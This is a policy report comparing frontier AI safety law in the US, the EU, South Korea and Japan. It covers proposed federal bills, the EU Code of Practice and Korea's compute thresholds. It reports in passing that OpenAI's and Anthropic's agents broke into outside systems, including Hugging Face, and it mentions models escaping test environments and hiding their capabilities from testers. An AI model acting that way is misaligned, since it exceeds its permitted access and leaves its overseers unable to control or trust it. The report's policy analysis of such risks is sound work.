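In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders then tried to use the annual defence bill to override state AI laws, but gave up in December. Within days, Trump signed an order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of broadband money. But a president cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned.

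The attempts in Congress failed partly because they would have restricted the states without replacing state safety rules with federal ones.

In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a draft Great American AI Act, which would have created federal duties much like California's, with fines of up to $1 million a day. Large developers would also have had to hire auditors licensed by the Commerce Department's testing centre, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, though not from regulating how people use them.

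Reports differed on how much state law the draft would override. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that state frontier laws would survive. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document from Trahan's office that says the laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call points out that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and pre-empting it. The document is the better guide because it comes from the sponsors.

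Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft turned the existing floor of state law into "a federal ceiling". Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but that such broad pre-emption would make it do more harm than good. *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reported that many observers expected the draft to fail because parts of the industry and some members of Congress opposed it.

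### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues turned the frontier part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of companies, with those in a higher tier also subject to the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
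|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; have outsiders audit compliance every year |
| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Let a licensed verifier judge whether the safeguards are adequate |

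By counting spending as well as revenue, the sponsors could reach a company that spends billions on research before it sells much.

An auditor would check whether the company did what it promised in its framework, which is roughly what a court could examine under SB 53. A verifier would decide whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, and could demand unredacted records at any time. The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for frameworks. Together these provisions would take part of the judgement about risk away from the developer, which neither state law does.

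The verifier applies an odd standard, though. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and sees a 1% chance that it causes a $1 trillion disaster. On a simple calculation, the expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. A safety regulator for aircraft or nuclear plants would be unlikely to accept a 1% chance of catastrophe just because the product was very useful. Here, the developer would also get much of the benefit from a risk borne by other people.

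The developer also hires its own verifier. The sponsors tried to limit this conflict of interest by requiring verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

Another weakness is that officials could raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover dangerous models trained with fewer operations.

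Under the bill's most forceful provision, a verifier that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on fresh findings, and the government would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. Because the provision covers internal use, the government could have used a similar power on the agents that attacked Hugging Face, if it had judged the danger catastrophic.

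This would also restrain the government, because federal officials would have no other way to restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue over whether the new procedure would have applied to the suspension of Fable 5, since officials ordered it on national security grounds. If it had applied, Anthropic would have received written reasons and could have taken the government to court under a fixed procedure.

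The sponsors narrowed pre-emption to rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, but their summary gives no expiry date for it. The summary describes a ban on "new" state obligations and then names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois bill as its targets. State attorneys general could enforce the federal duties instead. The summary also omits the June draft's protection for whistleblowers.

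LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, by mid-September, committees had approved eleven AI bills but the full House had voted on none of them. The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December and will lapse, along with every other unfinished bill, when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

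### The rival federal plans

Other members of Congress would give the government more power over dangerous models, or leave more power with the states.

| Proposal | Stage reached | Who could stop a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | Discussion draft, partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act | Mainly the developer, though attorneys general could seek court orders over violations |
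| FRONTIER Act (July) | Introduced in the House, not passed | The commerce secretary, for a limited time |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | Introduced in the House, not passed | The Homeland Security Department |
| Senate draft (September) | Under negotiation, with no text published by mid-September | The federal government, subject to a challenge in court |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September) | Introduced, not passed | Congress, by banning such models in advance |
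| SAFE AI Act (November) | Published outline | The federal government, in an emergency |

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The incident with OpenAI's agents had just shown that a company can fail to notice in time that it needs to use these controls.

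In the Senate, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill with a duty of care. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that companies would have to design their most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. A developer can defend itself under SB 53 by showing that it followed its own framework, but a duty of care would let a court find the framework itself inadequate. The government could also block a release. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing, and the negotiators were still arguing about who would run the tests. Their draft would also override state AI laws.

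A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). The magazine objected that the ban would cover models already in use. The ban would not rely on any assessment, so companies would not have to judge their own products, but its effect would depend on how well legislators define the precursor traits.

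The SAFE AI Act would let states keep stronger laws. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the bill on 19 November. It includes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs called the plan "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy wanted room for safeguards in her own state, Utah, so the resistance to pre-emption does not come only from Democratic states.

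This difference affects California's recommendations, published the day before. The SAFE AI Act would let the state adopt its own baseline standards, but the FRONTIER Act would probably block any that dealt with transparency, audits or incident reports.

### One national rule or fifty

Supporters of pre-emption want to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Trahan's office argued that the federal government could apply the standards better, which is plausible, since few states can hire people who can test a frontier model or see classified intelligence about weapons. OpenAI also wants national rules, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the company's proposal for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law.

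So far the differences between state laws are a modest problem. New York copied most of California's law, and a company can satisfy both reporting deadlines by meeting the shorter one. The differences will grow if California sets its own standards and other states do the same. But a national minimum would reduce them, because a state satisfied with the federal rules would have less reason to write its own.

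On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, made a public safety case to the Senate for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. They cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, and asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. The incidents are good evidence that voluntary promises were not enough, but weaker evidence for keeping state control, because SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

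The other argument against strict rules is competition with China. If American developers have to wait for approval and Chinese ones don't, the United States could lose its lead and still face the danger. This is a serious objection to a pause or a slow licensing system. It is a much weaker objection to requiring frameworks and incident reports, which the leading American companies already produce. An emergency power subject to court review would also rarely delay anyone.

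### Trump and the word "guardrails"

Any of these bills would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. The White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

On 14 September, Trump called fears that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, September 2026). Three weeks later he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust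 regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, November 2026).

Trump did not explain how a guardrail differs from robust regulation. A bill based on published frameworks and incident reports might fit his description of a guardrail, while a power to block releases looks more like robust regulation. Congress had not created a power to block releases, but Trump's Commerce Department had already made Anthropic suspend a model.

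## The European Union: self-assessment becomes a legal duty

Since 2 August 2025, EU law has required developers of the most capable AI models to assess and reduce severe risks. A year later the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to demand evidence from them, fine them and order their models off the market. Developers still assess their own models first, but they have to justify their assessments to officials who can reject them.

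### Which models the AI Act covers

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The draft sorted AI systems by use and placed heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software for choosing job applicants. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations.

Those rules have two levels. Developers of general-purpose models must normally keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) reproduces the further duties for developers of models with "systemic risk". They must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report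 serious incidents and protect their models against theft and attack.

A systemic risk must be specific to the most capable models, have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread widely, for example through the many products built on one model. The definition covers harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss.

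The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that a developer can contest this presumption by showing that its model does not present such risks. The Commission can change the criteria as technology advances, and must publish a list of the models covered.

Experts wrote the EU's guidance on these duties on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to them. In July 2025 they warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update it or add measures of capability.

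### What Bletchley contributed

The summits did not cause the EU to regulate these models. The European Parliament had voted for duties on their developers in June 2023, and legislators were in the last weeks of negotiation when the Bletchley summit met that November. They reached a deal in December.

The AI Act's wording suggests that Bletchley influenced how EU lawmakers described the danger. Recital 110, an explanatory passage in the Act, says that "international approaches" had identified deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that also appears in the Bletchley Declaration. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities also uses the declaration's expression "match or exceed". But much of the recital's list of specific dangers, including models that copy themselves, closely follows a code of conduct that the G7 published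 two days before the Bletchley summit.

Later that November, France, Germany and Italy, which had all endorsed the declaration, proposed that developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct, initially without penalties. If they had prevailed, EU law would have been much closer to what companies promised in Seoul six months later.

### From framework to model report

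The Act sets out what developers must achieve but gives little detail on how. The Commission published a Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to provide that detail. Independent experts wrote it over nine months, with comments from companies and civil society. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety and security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

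Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet the underlying duties either way. A developer that follows the code can use it to show compliance with the Act. One that does not must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", in the words of the Act as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

The safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, first requires a company to adopt a safety framework. The company must do so within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has, or will have, a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give an unredacted copy to the Commission's AI Office. In the framework, the company must estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached.

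The company next identifies the risks. Four are compulsory:

- helping people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of control
- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulating large populations or important decision-makers

Signatories cannot choose which of the main dangers to cover, and they must also look for other systemic risks, for instance to privacy or democratic processes. OpenAI removed political persuasion from its framework in April 2025, but in the EU it has to assess manipulation because it is a signatory.

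For each risk, the company works out how harm could happen, tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate may be a number or a word such as "moderate". Testers must be at least as skilled at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers the company is worried about, and they must try to keep the model from hiding what it can do.

The company then sets "risk tiers", the code's version of risk thresholds. It must define them by capability, in measurable terms, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached, so that a threshold always remains as its models improve. It must also justify why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin in case a test understates the danger or a safeguard fails.

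The company may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must strengthen its safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary withhold or recall the model. The code makes no exception here for what competitors do. OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote such exceptions into their own policies, but they have signed the code, so they could not proceed in the EU just because a rival was careless.

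The company must give the AI Office a Model Report by the day of release, explaining in detail why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that reasoning. It must also supply its test results and at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Officials can ask for more examples, which makes it harder for a company to show them only flattering ones. The company must normally update the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

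A company can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it has sent an interim version and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. The public could then be using a model for three weeks before officials see all the evidence.

### Outside evaluators

Companies must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the code. The company has to show this with benchmark scores and an analysis of how harm could happen.

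The other exception applies when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The company must have started looking early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and must take the missing evaluation into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is understandable because few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous biological abilities. But a company in a hurry may be tempted to treat a poor response to its call as permission to proceed without an evaluator.

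Evaluators must not depend on the developer financially. They are entitled to adequate access, computing power and time, and the code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable minimum for most tests. OpenAI gave SecureBio less time, with 15 business days between receiving access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report. This is not necessarily a breach, because the 20 days are only an example and OpenAI also used other testers.

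After release, companies must give outside researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. None of the companies that Stelling and colleagues studied had made such a promise in its own framework.

The code also sets deadlines for an initial report on a serious incident, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

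### What the code adds to the Seoul commitments

| Subject | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to assess | The company chooses | Four compulsory risks, plus any others it identifies | Which additional risks count as systemic |
| Thresholds | The company sets them | The company sets measurable tiers and justifies them to the AI Office | How dangerous a model must be to reach each tier |
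| Stopping | Only "in the extreme", if safeguards cannot keep risk below the thresholds | Whenever the company finds the risk unacceptable | Whether the risk is acceptable |
| Outside evaluation | The company explains outsiders' role, "if at all" | Compulsory, with two exceptions | Which qualified evaluators to use |
| Disclosure | Public, with exceptions for safety and commercial secrets | Full documents to the AI Office; public summaries where necessary | What to leave out of the summaries |

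The most important decision, how much risk to accept, is in the right-hand column. Two companies could set quite different tiers for biological weapons, as they did under the Seoul commitments, and the code has no common limit for judging which is right. The AI Office also does not have to approve a model before release.

Officials can now see each company's reasoning and act on it. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it and require the company to reduce a risk. A regulation in force since 10 August 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, sets out how companies must grant that access and how the Commission can appoint independent experts. Britain's institute has no comparable right.

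The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Refusing a request for information is itself punishable, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The public learns less than the regulator, because companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* still describes this as a significant improvement on what companies had been publishing.

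### Who signed, and who objected

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies and organisations that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller European developers, such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias, and the safety chapter may never apply to them. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

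Meta refused to sign the code of practice, and no major Chinese developer has signed it. These companies must still comply with the Act if they offer a model it covers in the EU. Mistral has signed, so if one of its models counts as having systemic risk, its failure to publish a safety framework after Seoul becomes a legal problem.

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The second claim has some basis, because Article 55 of the Act requires developers to evaluate their models but does not say that outsiders must take part, while the code usually requires it. But a company that considers this excessive can propose another way of complying, so the objection is a better reason not to sign the code than to abandon it.

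xAI supported the safety rules but called the copyright provisions an overreach. Google signed while warning that the Act and the code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. More than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, went further that month and asked the Commission to postpone the main duties by two years, both for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems.

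In April 2025, two months after Vance's speech in Paris, the US mission to the EU had already written to the Commission to oppose the code as then drafted. Washington's position has become harder to defend since American officials suspended Fable 5 without a published procedure like the EU's.

Others complained that the drafters had asked too little. In March 2025 several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the third draft made assessing some risks to fundamental rights and democracy optional. The final text only partly addresses this objection. Discrimination and threats to democratic processes are among the examples that companies must consider when they look for further risks, but not among the four compulsory risks. A company can therefore consider discrimination and conclude that it is not a systemic risk of its model.

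The number of commitments for models with systemic risk also fell, from 16 in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to ten in the final version. This is weak evidence of dilution, since drafters can merge commitments without removing their content. The third draft had no numerical performance indicators, which would have made it simpler for officials to tell whether a company was complying. The chairs acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints, but thought the safety chapter was the best framework of its kind in the world.

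### What the simplification package delayed

The companies that wanted a two-year pause got part of it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus or AI Omnibus, and legislators later adopted it. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the package postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The rules for high-risk systems outside regulated products had been due to apply in August 2026.

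The package did not postpone the duties on models with systemic risk. While legislators were still negotiating, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay would not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, and those powers took effect on schedule. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, but the original Act already included that transition period.

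So the EU postponed many of its rules on everyday harms, such as unfair hiring software, and kept the ones on catastrophic risk. At the time of Bletchley, campaigners had feared that governments would put catastrophic risk ahead of everyday harms. But the omnibus also adds a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

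### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter had asked for a whistleblower channel a year earlier because they thought existing legal protection was inadequate.

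On 11 September, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, according to an AFP report cited in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

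In October the Commission was investigating both companies over the break-ins, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

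The Commission also consulted its scientific panel, whose members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as their chair. Three years earlier, he had helped score companies' voluntary policies for the Bletchley summit. According to the Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models and AI that improves itself.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had not fined any developer under these rules.

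The AI Office's staff may struggle to keep up with the companies. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Earlier in the year, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, Pisonero Hernández of the news service Agence Europe reported. The chairs had recommended 100 for the safety unit alone, and suggested copying the British institute, which pays well above normal government rates and recruits directly from the leading developers.

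The two cases also raise the difficult question of whether the Act's duties cover incidents during testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and Constantin writes that lawyers doubt the duties apply to such incidents. But Article 55 tells developers to deal with risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as its release and use, and people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment.

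Both provisions make sense if the duties cover the whole development of a model that eventually goes on sale, but not an experiment that never leaves the laboratory. The Commission's case would then depend partly on whether each model was already on the EU market when it escaped, or reached it later. Timing is a further problem in OpenAI's case, because its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them.

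If the companies' lawyers are right, the Commission could recall a dangerous product but might have no authority over the tests that come before it. Developers alone would then still decide whether those tests are safe to run.

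## South Korea, Japan, India and China: four other routes

South Korea, Japan, India and China all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but they have since treated severe risk from frontier models differently. South Korea wrote safety duties for the most powerful models into law, while Japan passed a law without penalties. India's government preferred guidelines to a statute. China has strict rules for AI services offered to the public, but deals with catastrophic risk mainly through guidance and voluntary promises.

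| Government | Summit texts it endorsed | Binding national rules | Main guidance or voluntary texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Bletchley, both Seoul texts, Paris, New Delhi | AI Basic Act and its decree, in force since January 2026 | Ministry guidelines on applying the Act |
| Japan | Bletchley, both Seoul texts, Paris, New Delhi | AI promotion law of 2025, without penalties | AI Basic Plan and guidelines of December 2025 |
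| India | Bletchley, the Seoul ministers' statement, Paris, New Delhi | No general AI statute; rules on labelling AI-generated media | AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 |
| China | Bletchley, Paris, New Delhi | Rules on generative AI services (2023) and on labelling (2025) | Safety governance framework of 2025; companies' safety commitments |

### South Korea: a safety duty in search of a model

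South Korea made its plan for an AI safety institute official at the Seoul summit, according to 유, 노 and colleagues at the country's Software Policy and Research Institute. The institute opened in November 2024. A month later the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. The act's first article, as translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), combines protecting human rights with "strengthening national competitiveness". The science ministry told reporters that the law was mainly meant to help the domestic industry grow.

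*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that officials also called South Korea's safety duties for frontier AI a world first. That claim is hard to accept, since the EU's duties had already applied for more than five months and California's for three weeks.

Article 32 requires the companies it covers to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of their AI systems, and to set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents. The companies still assess themselves, but they must submit the results to the science minister, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) explains.

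The government's decree setting out detailed rules under the law limits Article 32 to systems that meet three conditions. The developer must have used at least 10²⁶ operations to train the system, the system must use state-of-the-art AI technology, and it must pose a risk of wide and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. The ZDNet Korea article *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026) stresses that a system must meet all three.

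The computing threshold matches California's and is ten times the EU's. California automatically covers any model that passes the threshold, but in South Korea a company can still argue that its model is no longer state of the art or does not threaten enough people. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations falls outside Article 32, however dangerous it is.

When the law took effect, the government believed that no model in South Korea or abroad met the conditions, and it does not appear to have named one since. Outsiders can't easily check, because developers rarely publish their training compute. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If that is right, the model was above the compute threshold, so the ministry either used a lower estimate or thought the model failed another condition. The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and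 Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported in September 2025 that officials expected models above the threshold to arrive soon.

According to the law firm Baker Botts, the draft decree applied the law to conduct abroad that affects the South Korean market. Large foreign companies such as OpenAI and Google have to appoint a local representative.

A different part of the law covers "high-impact" AI, defined by its use in fields such as drinking water, nuclear plants, hiring and lending. Here too the company must first judge for itself, before launch, whether its product is high-impact, and the ministry asks it to do so before requesting an official opinion, according to a lawyer's column, *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (정, 2026). A frontier model that Article 32 does not cover could still be covered when someone uses it to help run a power station. But in January the government thought no domestic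 service was high-impact yet either.

### Small fines, postponed

The ministry can order a company to suspend or correct a violation. A company that ignores the order can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000), roughly a fiftieth of California's maximum for one violation. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), an analysis for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that such a fine means little to most medium-sized or large companies.

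The ministry has suspended most investigations and fines until at least January 2027. It made an exception for serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations, according to the US government's International Trade Administration. That exception suits ordinary product safety better than catastrophic risk, because officials could investigate only after the harm had occurred. The duties themselves still apply. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that in December 2025 the ministry rejected calls to suspend them. But IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect of suspending enforcement as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

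Companies have also lacked final instructions. The ministry's notice on how to meet the Article 32 duties was still a draft in August 2026, when the software industry group BSA asked for a postponement (*「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서*, 2026). In December the Korea Enterprises Federation, the main employers' group, asked the government to extend the suspension of fines (김, *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”*, ETNews, 2026). It argued that fining companies before the detailed standards were settled was unfair. Small companies have a better claim to more time than frontier developers. In a 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, 98% of 101 South Korean AI start-ups said they were not ready for the law, but hardly any start-up could afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations.

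### Is compute the wrong test?

The most serious criticism of Article 32 is that training compute, on which its threshold is based, does not reliably predict risk. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, makes this argument. It recommends dropping the threshold and having the country's safety institute test AI systems after release, record failures and publish its findings.

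The decree's extra conditions resolve half of this criticism, because they let the ministry leave out a large but harmless model. They don't cover a dangerous model trained with less compute. Testing after release, as ITIF proposes, is too late for a model whose weights are already public, or for one that causes harm inside the developer's laboratory. The institute could usefully test products already on sale, but somebody would still have to check the most capable models earlier.

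Lee adds that the law's paperwork mostly covers process, with little about whether the resulting system is safe. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister responsible for AI policy, answered critics in January by telling reporters that "the legislation didn't pass because it's perfect," but because the country needed a foundation for further discussion.

That discussion has mostly favoured light rules. South Korea "has no room to slow down", according to the headline of 서울신문's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다”* (2026). In the article, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, called for responsible development rather than a slower pace. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports that in November the presidential committee on AI strategy decided that ministries should normally amend existing laws instead of writing new ones, and should clarify companies' duties rather than add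 to them. The committee allowed for fast legislation if AI misuse endangers lives and existing law is inadequate. It also set up a task force on superintelligence, which has until June 2027 to find ten ways of strengthening the national AI plan.

Some legislators want the law to go further. A bill introduced on 3 August by Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party and nine colleagues would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors argued that the present law lacks a proper system for such models. Another bill, from the Democratic Party's Kim Hyun, would make companies set limits on an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. Legislators proposed nine amendment bills in about six weeks, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026).

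Kim Sung-won's bill would fix the law's main defect by letting officials act on what a model can do, even if it fell below 10²⁶ operations. But a study group that advised the science ministry for about eight months has drafted a milder revision. According to *AI기본법 '용어 정비·최소규제 유지' 가닥…에이전트는 현재 법제로* (박, 2026), the group would tidy up the law's terms, keep regulation of general-purpose AI to a minimum and leave agents under the existing rules.

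### Japan: a law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed its first AI law on 28 May 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Japan* records that most of it took effect on 4 June and that the chapters on a national plan and a new headquarters were to follow within three months. The official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), has only 28 articles. Ten of them concern the headquarters, which includes every cabinet minister and is chaired by the prime minister.

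Japan's Cabinet Office gave two reasons for the law: the country was behind in developing and using AI, and many citizens were worried about it. The drafters gave priority to catching up. They left out strict rules and penalties to avoid discouraging investment, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act*. The paper traces the law to the government's ambition to make Japan the world's "most AI-friendly country".

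Under Japan's law, companies are supposed to use AI actively and cooperate with government policy. If a company behaves badly, officials can investigate, advise it and publish information about the case. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* says this can include the company's name. Being named may worry a Japanese company that sells to the public or depends on government contracts, but an American developer that already faces lawsuits and bad publicity at home has less reason to care. Japan cannot fine that developer under this law or order it to withdraw a model.

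Parliament passed the law and ministries must carry it out, but it places almost no enforceable duties on developers. It has no computing threshold and no special category for frontier models. Its examples of harm are crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement, and they do not include biological weapons or loss of control. The government approved non-binding guidelines on the proper development and use of AI on 19 December 2025 and its first AI Basic Plan four days later.

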